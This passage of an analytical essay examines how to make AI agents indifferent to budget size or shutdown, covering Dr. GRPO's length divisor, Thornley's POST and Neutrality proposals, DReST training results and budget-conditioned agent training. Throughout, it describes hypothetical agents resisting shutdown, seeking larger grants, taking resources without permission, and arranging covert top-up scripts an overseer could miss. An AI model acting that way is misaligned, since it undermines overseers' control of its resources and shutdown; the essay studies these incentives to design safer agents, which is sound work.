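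The overseer could set the penalty per unit spent directly. In the ordinary search, with a penalty of 0.02, the agent uses its whole budget and still asks for more when the request has an even chance of success. At 0.05, it still uses its whole budget but no longer asks when the chance is even. This is an improvement, but 10 extra units are still worth about 0.07 to the agent after subtracting the penalty for spending them, and it would ask if its chance of getting them were above about 80%. Their value reaches zero only at a penalty of 0.0693, where the agent also becomes indifferent to whether it searches.

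An overseer who is short of compute may be happy with an agent that asks for more only when the benefit to it outweighs the penalty for a larger budget. This is a sensible way to ration compute. But the agent still cares about the size of its budget, and would take units without permission if they were worth enough to it.

### What a divisor did to language models

Division can also go wrong when scores are negative. An agent that expects to score −1 whatever it does gets −0.10 per unit with a grant of 10 units and −0.05 with a grant of 20, so it has a reason to want the larger grant. If the overseer divides by spending instead of by the grant, the agent has a reason to waste units.

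Something similar happened in the training of language models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The model answers each question several times, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Each answer then gets a number called its advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

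GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and is 100 tokens long, each token gets a push of −0.01. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token gets only −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For right answers the effect is reversed, and short ones get the stronger push. (The divisor acts on the training update and leaves the reward alone, so the model isn't literally pursuing reward per token. The arithmetic pushes it in the same direction anyway.)

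Liu and colleagues fixed this by removing the division by length, along with another division by the spread of the group's rewards. In code, they suggest dividing by a constant instead of the length, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. They call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO kept writing longer answers even after its reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, answer length grew less freely, and wrong answers on the test questions were substantially shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. They also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 43.3% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, a record for such models at the time, though the choice of training questions and prompt also contributed.

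They found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they checked. PPO is an older training method, and its formula doesn't contain this division. They suspect programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

The divisor's share of the growth in length is less certain. During R1-Zero's training, the average length of its wrong answers rose from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, and that of its right answers from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, so the greater length of the wrong answers is not strong evidence of the divisor's effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because they tend to come from harder questions. *R²PO* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison on the first 100 questions of a school mathematics test. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown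 from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212. The growth in wrong answers is in the predicted direction, but both the effect and the sample are small.

The same divisor can even make answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained one model with GRPO and with a related method, GSPO, under otherwise identical conditions. Answers grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO, although both methods divide by length. They argue that right and wrong answers roughly balance in each GRPO update, which keeps the bias modest, whereas GSPO discards more of the wrong answers' tokens, so the preference for short right answers dominates. Multiplying each answer's contribution by its length cancelled the divisor, and accuracy on the same 2024 competition was up to 6.9 percentage points higher than with GSPO.

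Removing the divisor also has a drawback. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO, which does this, has updates that vary more from one batch to the next. Averaging over all the tokens in a group is another option, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that the relative weight of right and wrong answers then depends on which are longer.

A constant divisor is safe because nothing the model writes can change it. Lamb and colleagues use Dr. GRPO to train their budget-aware agents, partly because dividing by length can encourage longer failed attempts. The agents' rewards depend on the share of the grant they spend, so an agent that could influence its grant would have another reason to want a larger one. Spending 8 units uses 80% of a grant of 10 but 40% of a grant of 20, so a penalty based on that share would be smaller with the larger grant.

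## Can an agent have no preference between budgets of different sizes?

Compensation, benchmarks and divisors are all meant to make a large budget and a small one worth exactly the same to the agent. A small error in either direction gives the agent a reason to seek or avoid extra units. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a more robust design for agents that might resist shutdown. His agent ranks some pairs of outcomes and has no ranking between others. Applied to budgets, this design would have the agent rank outcomes with the same grant but never outcomes with different grants.

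### Ties and gaps

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. An agent is indifferent between two options if it finds each at least as good as the other. It has a preferential gap between them if it finds neither at least as good as the other. If you improve one of two options slightly, an indifferent agent will always prefer the improved one, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference. (Indifference here means an exact tie. An agent with a gap between budgets can still be indifferent to its budget in the wider sense of giving up nothing to change it.)

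Suppose an agent must choose between a grant of 10 and a grant of 20, and a bonus of 0.01 is added to the grant of 20. An agent that was indifferent between the two grants will now take the 20 every time, while an agent with a preferential gap between them will keep choosing at random.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) illustrates gaps with ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single utility scale can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as two flavors whose utilities differ. Your gap would presumably close if somebody added enough raisins to the mint. Thornley wants agents whose gaps stay open however large the improvement.

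An agent with gaps in its preferences can make bad trades. It might swap a grant of 10 and an expected score of 0.50 for a grant of 20, and then swap that for a grant of 10 and an expected score of 0.45. Each swap is acceptable on its own, but together they leave the agent worse off. A capable agent might notice this and protect itself by filling in its missing preferences. Thornley replies that it can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it, which some philosophers consider irrational but an agent can still do.

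### Why ordinary preferences cause trouble

In the 2024 paper, Thornley proves three theorems about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Roughly, the first is that an agent that prefers the button pressed, or prefers it unpressed, will act to bring that about. The second suggests that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The third is that a patient agent will accept losses now to influence the button later, and will accept larger losses the more patient it is.

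The second theorem shows why ties are hard to maintain. If an agent can compare every pair of outcomes, a short life and a long one can be exactly equal in value only by coincidence. Any improvement to one of them breaks the tie, and the agent then wants to live longer or shut down sooner, depending on which life was improved. Thornley's solution is to train agents that don't meet the theorem's assumption because they can't compare every pair of outcomes.

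Thorstad, who questioned the earlier theorems about power-seeking, also doubts that these theorems show shutdown to be difficult. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he points out that the first theorem assumes an agent that cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes might similarly accept a shutdown when someone asks for it. Thornley wouldn't object to training agents to care about people's wishes, but he wants another safeguard in case that training fails.

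### Ignoring the odds

Thornley's condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

An agent in the real world can rarely choose its length outright. Thornley argues that a competent agent will give every length at least a tiny probability whatever it does, because otherwise it could never learn from evidence that it had been wrong. It therefore chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different odds. He then adds a condition that he expects competent agents to meet anyway, which is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one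 of them more likely. For example, someone who has no preference between the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel has no reason to bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin.

Together these conditions imply a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another at every length, and better at some length, the agent chooses it, however the two options affect the odds. In his example, an agent that makes paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it:

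| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, 90% likely | 3 paperclips, 10% likely | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, 10% likely | 2 paperclips, 90% likely | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists the shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2, but a neutral agent allows it because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip at either length.

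Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better at some lengths and worse at others, such as an investment that pays off only if the agent runs for long enough. Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, for these cases. The agent works out the expected utility of each option at each length, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. It ignores the probability of each length under each option, so it acts as though it were certain that it couldn't affect the odds of shutdown. Designers decide how much a gain at one length counts against a gain at another by training the agent to treat certain pairs of lotteries as exactly equal.

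### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a training method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, and tested it on very simple agents. The agent moves around a gridworld, a small grid of squares with walls, and collects coins. The game ends after a set number of steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it. It plays the same grid many times in a row, and in each round the reward for a coin is

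λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c / m

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose. The current round is number i, there are k available lengths, and the agent chose that same length in n earlier rounds. The designers set λ between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.8 and two lengths to choose from, the multiplier is 1 in the first round. In the second, it is 0.89 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.12 if it switches. If the agent chose the same length 32 times in a row, the multiplier would fall to about 0.03. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between them. It does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as many coins as that length allows.

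Dividing by m gives a ratio, like the score an overseer gets from a benchmark. Division alone would only make the lengths tie, and an agent that did slightly better at one length would always choose it. The discount corrects for this by reducing the reward for a length the more often the agent chooses it, so small errors in m should shift the agent's choices only slightly.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths with equal probability. They trained the gridworld agents for 100 million steps with each of two standard methods, PPO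 and A2C, and tested them on new grids. In June 2026 the group published a new version of the paper with results for two larger language models.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, discounted reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, discounted reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1.00 | 0.01 |
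| Qwen3-8B, discounted reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, discounted reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better than the others on the grids they had trained on but worse on new ones, and the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the others from memorising the training grids. A neutrality of 0.75 is still some way from an even choice, since a steady split of about 79 to 21 between two lengths would produce it.

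The goal is for an agent in use to refuse to sacrifice anything to change the odds of different lengths, not just to choose between lengths at random. But the training never includes a chance to make such a sacrifice. The first evidence on this was weak. A smaller Llama model chose to influence its human overseer in 91% of 100 test prompts after ordinary training and in 47% after DReST, but a model that had learned only to pick between two answers at random would also score about 50%.

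The June experiments are more informative. In one prompt, the model has to draft a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of shutting down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, which lowers both scores by 1. An ordinary agent would change the odds because that raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral agent wouldn't. Over 500 such prompts, DReST lowered Qwen's average probability of changing the odds from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Qwen favoured changing them on 59% of the prompts before training and on 0.6% afterwards.

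Randomness alone can't explain this, because both models ended up well below 0.5, and Llama started below it. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and a model that interferes 30% of the time is far from that. The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions, so we still don't know how a frontier agent would behave over a long task.

### From lengths to grants

None of these papers substitutes the size of the agent's grant for the length of its life. They come closest in the June training prompts, where the model gets a longer life by choosing to "request extra runtime", and in the suggestion that AI companies train agents in settings where they can ask for more time or spend resources to keep running. Applying Neutrality+ to grants of tokens or money therefore extends the proposal.

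In the extended version, the agent has preferences only between outcomes with the same final grant. The designers give each possible grant, g, a fixed weight, w(g), and the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

the sum, over all grants g, of w(g) × E[score, given that plan and a final grant of g]

The weights add up to 1 and stay the same whatever the agent does.

In the search task, suppose there is always a small chance that the overseer will add 10 units without being asked. If the agent doesn't ask, it expects a score of 0.50 with a final grant of 10 and 0.75 with a final grant of 20. If it asks, it has one unit fewer either way and expects 0.464 or 0.732. Asking lowers the expected score at both grants, so the agent doesn't ask, whatever the weights. If it gets 20 units, it still uses them all, since that gives the best score among outcomes with a grant of 20.

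The same reasoning applies halfway through the task. A perfect searcher that has spent 5 units and found nothing wants a top-up if the overseer scores it against a benchmark for its final grant. With fixed weights, it still gains nothing by asking for one, because asking would lower its chance of success at either grant.

In the example of the foreseen cut, fixed weights can lower the agent's expected score. With weights of one half, the agent values the slow plan at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 and the quick plan at 0.6, so it always picks the quick plan. This is right at q = 0.9, but at q = 0.1 the agent scores 0.6 when it could have expected 0.9. The compensated agent acts as though no cut were coming, so it always picks the slow plan, which is wrong at q = 0.9.

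A weight is the designers' guess at the odds. If they give the cut a weight of 0.1, the agent always picks the slow plan. It changes its plan at a weight of 0.4, just as an ordinary agent does at a probability of 0.4. An overseer who can forecast cuts reasonably well could set the weights for each task before the agent can influence them. The agent would then prepare for likely cuts without gaining anything by preventing them, but it still couldn't use what it later learned about the odds.

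Like an agent scored against a benchmark, this agent would also give up something to learn the overseer's decision before choosing a plan. With equal weights it would give up as much as 0.2, but this is mostly harmless.

### Provoking a cut

An agent that ignores the probability of a budget cut also ignores how its own actions change that probability. Thornley gives an example where an agent can add $1 to its user's bank account by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it adds another $100. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%. An ordinary agent works, because working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not the agent shuts down early.

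The agent might have a crude way of searching that raises its chance of success by 0.01, whatever the size of its grant, but slows down everyone else's machines. If the overseer would almost certainly respond by cutting the agent's grant from 20 to 10, an ordinary agent avoids this method, but an agent with fixed weights uses it, and its real chance of success falls from 0.75 to about 0.51.

Thorstad compares such an agent to somebody who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he is better off keeping the money. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad adds that the loss has no upper limit. Suppose a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough to reach a second coin. A fully useful and neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could reach in the longer game. Cullen and colleagues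 acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do in a game of the length it chose.

The loss from choosing at random matters less for budgets. An agent with a free choice between 10 and 20 units in the search task would average 0.625 instead of 0.75, but the overseer can choose for it. Provoking budget cuts is a more serious problem. Thornley replies that the harm is limited, because people can shut down an agent that doesn't resist and retrain it, for example to dislike stealing. An overseer could likewise penalise the agent for slowing down other people's machines. But somebody has to notice each bad habit before training it away, and until then a threat to cut the budget has no effect on the agent.

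### Choosing which tasks get the large grant

Neutrality+ ignores how likely each grant is, but not which situations the grant arrives in. The selection objection is that an agent could exploit this by arranging for a particular grant to arrive mostly when the task is easy, which would raise its expected score at that grant without improving its work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent scores 1.0 on an easy task with a large grant and 0.9 with a small one, while on a hard task it scores 0.4 with a large grant and 0.1 with a small one. Half the tasks are easy, and the agent gives each grant a weight of one half. It doesn't yet know which kind of task it will face.

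| Which tasks get the large grant | Average with large grant | Average with small grant | Agent's weighted score | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all tasks, at random | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Half of the easy tasks and no hard ones | 1.000 | 0.367 | 0.683 | 0.525 |
| All of the hard tasks and no easy ones | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| All tasks except 2% of the easy ones | 0.697 | 0.900 | 0.798 | 0.699 |

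When grants are independent of difficulty, the weighted score and the true score are both 0.60. If the agent arranges for the large grant to arrive in half of the easy cases and none of the hard ones, its weighted score rises to 0.683 while the true score falls to 0.525. The large grant adds 0.3 on hard tasks and 0.1 on easy ones, so an overseer with enough money to give it for half the tasks should choose the hard ones, but the agent prefers to receive it only on easy ones.

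The last row is worse for a design meant to stop the agent from wanting a larger budget. The agent gets the large grant 99% of the time and keeps the small one for a few easy tasks, so its average with a small grant looks excellent. This raises its weighted score by almost 0.2, and it would give up nearly that much to set this up. The agent therefore has a strong reason to make a large grant almost certain, even though the design was supposed to make it ignore the odds of getting one.

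Thornley's conditions don't exclude this. Neutrality applies only if one option is at least as good as the other at every grant, and here one average rises while the other falls. Neutrality+ does apply, but it favours the manipulation. Thornley recognises the same problem with shutdown, where the literature calls it "managing the news". In his example, an agent awaits a coin toss that will decide how much it can earn. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the toss goes well. Building the robot raises the agent's expected earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its expected earnings in a short life at $2, so a neutral agent builds it.

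Thornley's main reply is that the agent has to commit itself before it learns whether the task is easy or hard. Once it knows, its weighted score is 0.95 for an easy task and 0.25 for a hard one, whatever the odds of each grant, so it has no reason to interfere. Committing in advance also takes resources. If the robot cost $1, the agent wouldn't build it, and with equal weights it would build it only if it cost less than about $0.42. Thornley adds that an agent that does commit will use the cheapest method, which will probably be easy for people to spot.

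These replies are weaker for budgets. Building a robot to guard a shutdown button is a big project, but an agent can write a few lines of code that request a top-up under certain conditions, or tell a sub-agent to do so. Such a script would look like routine maintenance, so an overseer could easily miss it.

Sometimes the agent doesn't need to commit itself. In the search task, suppose it plans from the start to ask for 10 more units only after finding its target. By then it has no use for them, but asking can't lower its score because it has already succeeded. Every run with a requested top-up is now a success, so those runs average a score of 1, while the average at a grant of 10 drops to 0.349. With equal weights, the plan is worth (1 + 0.349) / 2 = 0.674, compared with 0.625 for never asking.

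Thornley also expects that when committing in advance takes very little, the result will usually be fairly benign, because the agent would commit to shutting itself down at once unless the news was exceptionally good. An agent that shuts down immediately scores about the same whatever the news, so it loses little by choosing shutdown in most cases. With grants, the agent instead wants most of its tasks to fall under the grant at which difficulty matters least. In the table, that is the large grant, where easy and hard tasks differ by 0.6 instead of 0.8. If a grant of zero were also possible, every task would score 0 under it, and with equal weights the agent would do best to take zero nearly every time, which is safe but would leave the overseer with almost no work done.

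Designers could close the loophole by changing how the agent calculates its score at each grant. The agent would average over all tasks as if the grant had been fixed from the start, rather than over only the tasks in which it actually arrives. The large grant would then average 0.7 and the small one 0.5 however the grants were assigned, so the agent would gain nothing by choosing which tasks got the large grant. This amounts to running Holtman's planning model once for each possible grant and taking a weighted average of the results, so it is as hard to apply to most language-model agents as Holtman's model is.

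## What do systems trained under many budgets learn?

How a language-model agent treats its budget depends mostly on what it picked up in training, and often that is very little.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer hard questions by searching the web. They limited how often it could use each of its two tools, a search engine and a page reader.

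| Limit per tool | Agent sees its balance | Correct answers | Searches per question | Cents per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 5.2 |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 8.0 |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 9.9 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 6.8 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 30 nearly doubled the number of searches, presumably because the lower limit had cut some runs short. Raising it from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agent stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck, leaving most of its allowance unused.

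In the last row, the agent had a "Budget Tracker", which starts with advice on searching at different budget levels and then lists, after every tool call, how much the agent has used and how much is left. With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it had without the tracker and with a limit of 100. At a limit of 100, the tracker raised its accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%, and the agent kept improving at limits where the ordinary agent had levelled off. Across three models and three sets of questions, the tracker added between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points.

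An agent that ignores its budget has little to gain from a larger one, so teaching it to use its budget well also increases its incentive to get more.

### Does it help to tell an agent its budget?

The tracker combines figures with advice, and Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of other added text. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran an open coding model on short programs with bugs and gave some runs a placebo, a sentence saying only that the task belonged to a batch of evaluations. With no cap apart from a distant safety limit, the model fixed the program in 73.5% of runs. A cap that allowed about two attempts reduced this to 53.5%. Telling the model about the cap raised the figure to 57.9%, but the placebo raised it to 60.7%, so the gain from disclosure is not evidence that knowing the budget helped.

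A running countdown did no better than a neutral line in the same place. But the model wrote a complete program on every turn and had about two turns, so it had little to plan. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) also found no significant change in the pass rate when every tool result showed the tokens used and remaining (12 passes in 16 runs against 14 in 24), although the agent used the figures to stop in time.

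Stronger models respond more to their limits, but not all in the same way. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra used almost all of its time, while Claude Fable 5.2 chose to stop after using 82% to 88%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, even though no run reached its limit. GLM-5.3 worked for the same number of hours and scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

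So Opus 5.5 would do better if somebody raised the time budget stated in its instructions, even if it never used most of the extra hours.

A model can also notice a limit without managing it well. In *R³-Bench* (2026), models work through six problems on one shared budget. Four models made a real change of strategy in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, and two others never did. Every model did worse on the last problem than on the first.

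### Training with budgets drawn at random

Lamb and colleagues tried to teach agents to manage a budget by training them under many budgets. They used two Qwen3.5 language models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent does everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. In BabyAI, it follows written instructions to move around a small grid and handle objects.

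A separate policy was trained for each environment and each resource. The AppWorld budgets limited steps, generated tokens or app calls, and the BabyAI budgets limited turns. Before each attempt, the training software drew a task and, independently, one of six starting budgets. For the 9B model in AppWorld, the step budgets were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. These were based on the number of steps used by an agent trained on success alone. The smallest would have covered about 1% of that agent's attempts and the largest about 90%. The agent being trained saw its starting budget, which it could not change, and its remaining balance after every turn. The result is a budget-conditioned policy, which adapts its behaviour to the budget it is told it has.

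Let R be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let c be the agent's spending divided by its grant, so that it has overspent if c is above 1. Lamb and colleagues compare ten rules for turning R and c into a reward:

- Trunc stops the attempt at the limit and pays R for what the agent has done by then.
- Gate lets the attempt run on, but pays 0 if the agent overspends. Gate-Neg pays −1.
- Linear-Mag subtracts half of the overspent share, (c − 1)/2, up to a maximum of 0.5. Exp-Mag shrinks the reward for a success exponentially as overspending grows.
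- Sigmoid-Gate subtracts a penalty that starts at 0 when the agent reaches its limit and climbs smoothly towards 1.
- Linear-Cost subtracts c/2 from the first unit onwards, up to a maximum of 1. Sigmoid also penalises spending within the grant, on a smooth curve.
- Rate charges a fixed price for any overspending. Each grant has its own price, which rises while the agent overspends on more than 5% of its attempts at that grant and falls otherwise.
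- Dual adds the penalties of Rate and Linear-Mag, capped at 0.5 each.

The next table applies their formulas to three attempts. A rule's regret is how many percentage points its within-budget success falls below that of the best rule at the same grant. The last column averages each rule's regret over eight combinations of model, environment and resource.

| Rule | Success using 80% of the grant | Success using 120% | Failure using 120% | Average regret |
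|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 | −0.60 to −0.10 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 1 | 0 (stopped at 100%) | 0 (stopped at 100%) | 7.56 |
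| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 14.01 |

Linear-Mag does worst, perhaps because a success that overspends by a fifth still earns 0.90, so the agent has little reason to stay within its grant. Gate-Neg generally gives the highest compliance, the share of attempts that end within the grant when nobody enforces it. But it rewards failing within budget more than succeeding just outside it, so it loses some successes.

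Gate and Trunc pay the same for every attempt in the table, yet cutting the agent off has more than twice the regret of letting it run on for no reward. Gate was also within two points of the best rule at 39.8% of grants, compared with 20.5% for Trunc. Lamb and colleagues point out that under Gate the steps beyond the limit stay in the training data. If another attempt at the same task succeeds within the grant, training makes the overspending steps less likely. Under Trunc, the agent never takes those steps, so it learns nothing from them. (Trunc does save the compute that the extra steps would use.)

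### What the training changed

Before this training, the models performed poorly under budgets, even though they received the same notices. Within a 36-step budget, the untrained 9B model succeeded on 37% of AppWorld tasks and the untrained 4B model on 19%. Under token budgets, the untrained 9B model exceeded the limit on more than half of its attempts.

Training on success alone helped the agent learn to do the errands, but it still spent about the same amount whatever its grant, even though it could read its balance on every turn.

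The better budget rules improved both within-budget success and compliance. Their agents used more steps and tokens when they had larger grants, and more on hard tasks than on easy ones. They also did more in each step when steps were scarce. With 10 steps, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32 steps, while the agent trained on success alone made about one call per step throughout. Under a limit on app calls, however, the number of calls agents made depended mostly on how hard the task was and changed little with the grant.

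The skill carried over to budgets not used in training. The 9B model trained with 10 to 29 steps kept its advantage when tested with 4 to 36. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, its success kept rising beyond 29 steps. The gains also held on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks, with no further training. The new token budgets, however, all fell between the smallest and largest used in training, and the BabyAI tests included no new budgets.

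Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each. When Lamb and colleagues repeated Linear-Mag with different random seeds, the three runs differed by around ten percentage points at mid-sized grants, so the small gap between Dual and Gate is little evidence of a real difference. No rule produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues advise anyone with a strict limit to keep enforcing it from outside the system.

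An agent trained this way passes one of the two tests for indifference, because its score rises when somebody gives it a larger budget. The other test is whether it would give anything up to get one.

### Why this training never rewards a larger grant

Lamb and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO, which makes an attempt's steps more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the mean reward of its group

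Each group consists of eight attempts that share one task and one grant. Suppose, with invented results, that two groups work on the same task under Gate:

| Grant | Successes out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

The group with 20 units does better, but the advantages add up to zero in both groups. Whatever the larger grant adds to all eight attempts raises the mean by the same amount and cancels out, so the difference between the two grants gives no training signal. The same cancellation weakens the Rate rule. If all eight attempts overspend, they all get the same penalty, so it has no effect. Dual still works in such a group because its penalty also grows with the amount overspent.

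The group mean resembles a benchmark based on the agent's own record, but the random draw is what stops the agent from learning to seek larger grants. The software draws each group's grant, and the agent can't influence the result. Lamb and colleagues show that subtracting the mean leaves the average direction of training unchanged, at least before some filtering of the data. If a group mixed grants of 10 and 20, well-funded attempts would tend to beat the mean, and training would reinforce whatever the agent happened to do in them. Over many groups this would average out, because nothing the agent did had brought it the larger grant. Giving every attempt in a group the same grant removes this noise.

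Training of this kind never rewards an agent for raising its grant. This is an inference from how the training works, because Lamb and colleagues do not test for indifference. Within-budget success still rises with the grant, so extra budget would be valuable to any agent that pursues success, but the training never gave these agents a way to act on that. It also never discouraged asking for more, so a model that already had a habit of asking probably still has it.

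### If the agent could ask during training

The shared grant gives no protection once an agent can change its grant partway through an attempt. Suppose designers add the "ask" from the search task. If the agent asks in half the attempts in a group, the expected score is 0.598 for those attempts and 0.50 for the rest. The group's expected mean is 0.549, so asking has an average advantage of +0.049 and not asking has −0.049. Training will gradually teach the agent to ask.

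Designers could try to prevent this by comparing each attempt only with others that ended up with the same grant. That works for an agent deciding whether to ask at the outset. But it amounts to a difference mark based on the final grant, which tempts an unlucky agent to ask once work is under way. If an agent has spent 5 of its 10 units in vain and carries on, it falls 0.207 below the average for attempts with 10 units. If it asks, it falls 0.129 below the average for 20 units when the overseer agrees and 0.258 below the average for 10 when the overseer refuses, or 0.193 on average. Asking is now slightly better, and training would teach the agent to do it whenever a search starts badly. (These figures assume that the other attempts do as well as the best possible searcher and don't ask.)

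A better option is to let the agent ask but make asking useless. The software could add 10 units to a random half of the attempts, whether or not the agent asks. Asking would then only waste a unit, so training would discourage it at both grants. The agent would learn to behave much like one that plans as though its actions can't affect its grant, and nobody would have to edit a planning model. In real use, however, asking sometimes works, and an agent that finds this out may stop behaving as it did in training.

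An agent could learn to handle cuts the same way. Lamb and colleagues fix the grant for the whole attempt and suggest budgets that change partway through as future work. If the training software cut budgets at random, the agent would learn to plan for cuts at the rate it had met in training. In the foreseen cut, it would learn the slow plan if cuts came in 30% of attempts and the quick plan if they came in 50%. It would gain nothing by resisting a cut, because resistance would never have stopped one during training. But like an agent with fixed weights, it would plan with odds that someone else chose, and would do badly if real cuts were much more or less common than those in training.

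### Time limits and interruptions

Two older results show that the way a learning algorithm treats a limit matters a lot. Many algorithms estimate the future reward to expect from each situation. After every step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. When a time limit ends an attempt, there is no next situation, so the programmer has to decide what to use instead of its estimate.

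In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the limit is part of the task, the programmer should set the value of future rewards at the limit to zero and tell the agent how much time it has left. Without that information, the same situation would seem to the agent to be worth a lot at some times and nothing at others. If the limit is only a convenient way to restart the agent periodically during training, the programmer should instead use the estimated value of the situation in which the attempt stopped. The agent then learns as though it could have carried on.

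Applied to a budget, the first treatment produces something like the budget-conditioned policies of Lamb and colleagues. The agent learns that the slow plan is worth nothing with 5 units, so it picks the quick plan. Under the second treatment, an agent that runs out of budget halfway through the slow plan still gets credit for the score it would have reached. It therefore learns to ignore its budget limit, like an agent whose planning model leaves out the limit.

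Designers could adapt the second treatment to a cut from 10 units to 5. When the cut happens, they would credit the agent with its estimated future reward under the old grant, then have it learn separately how to use the 5 units. This would build the compensatory reward into the learning algorithm, and the agent would again fail to prepare for cuts.

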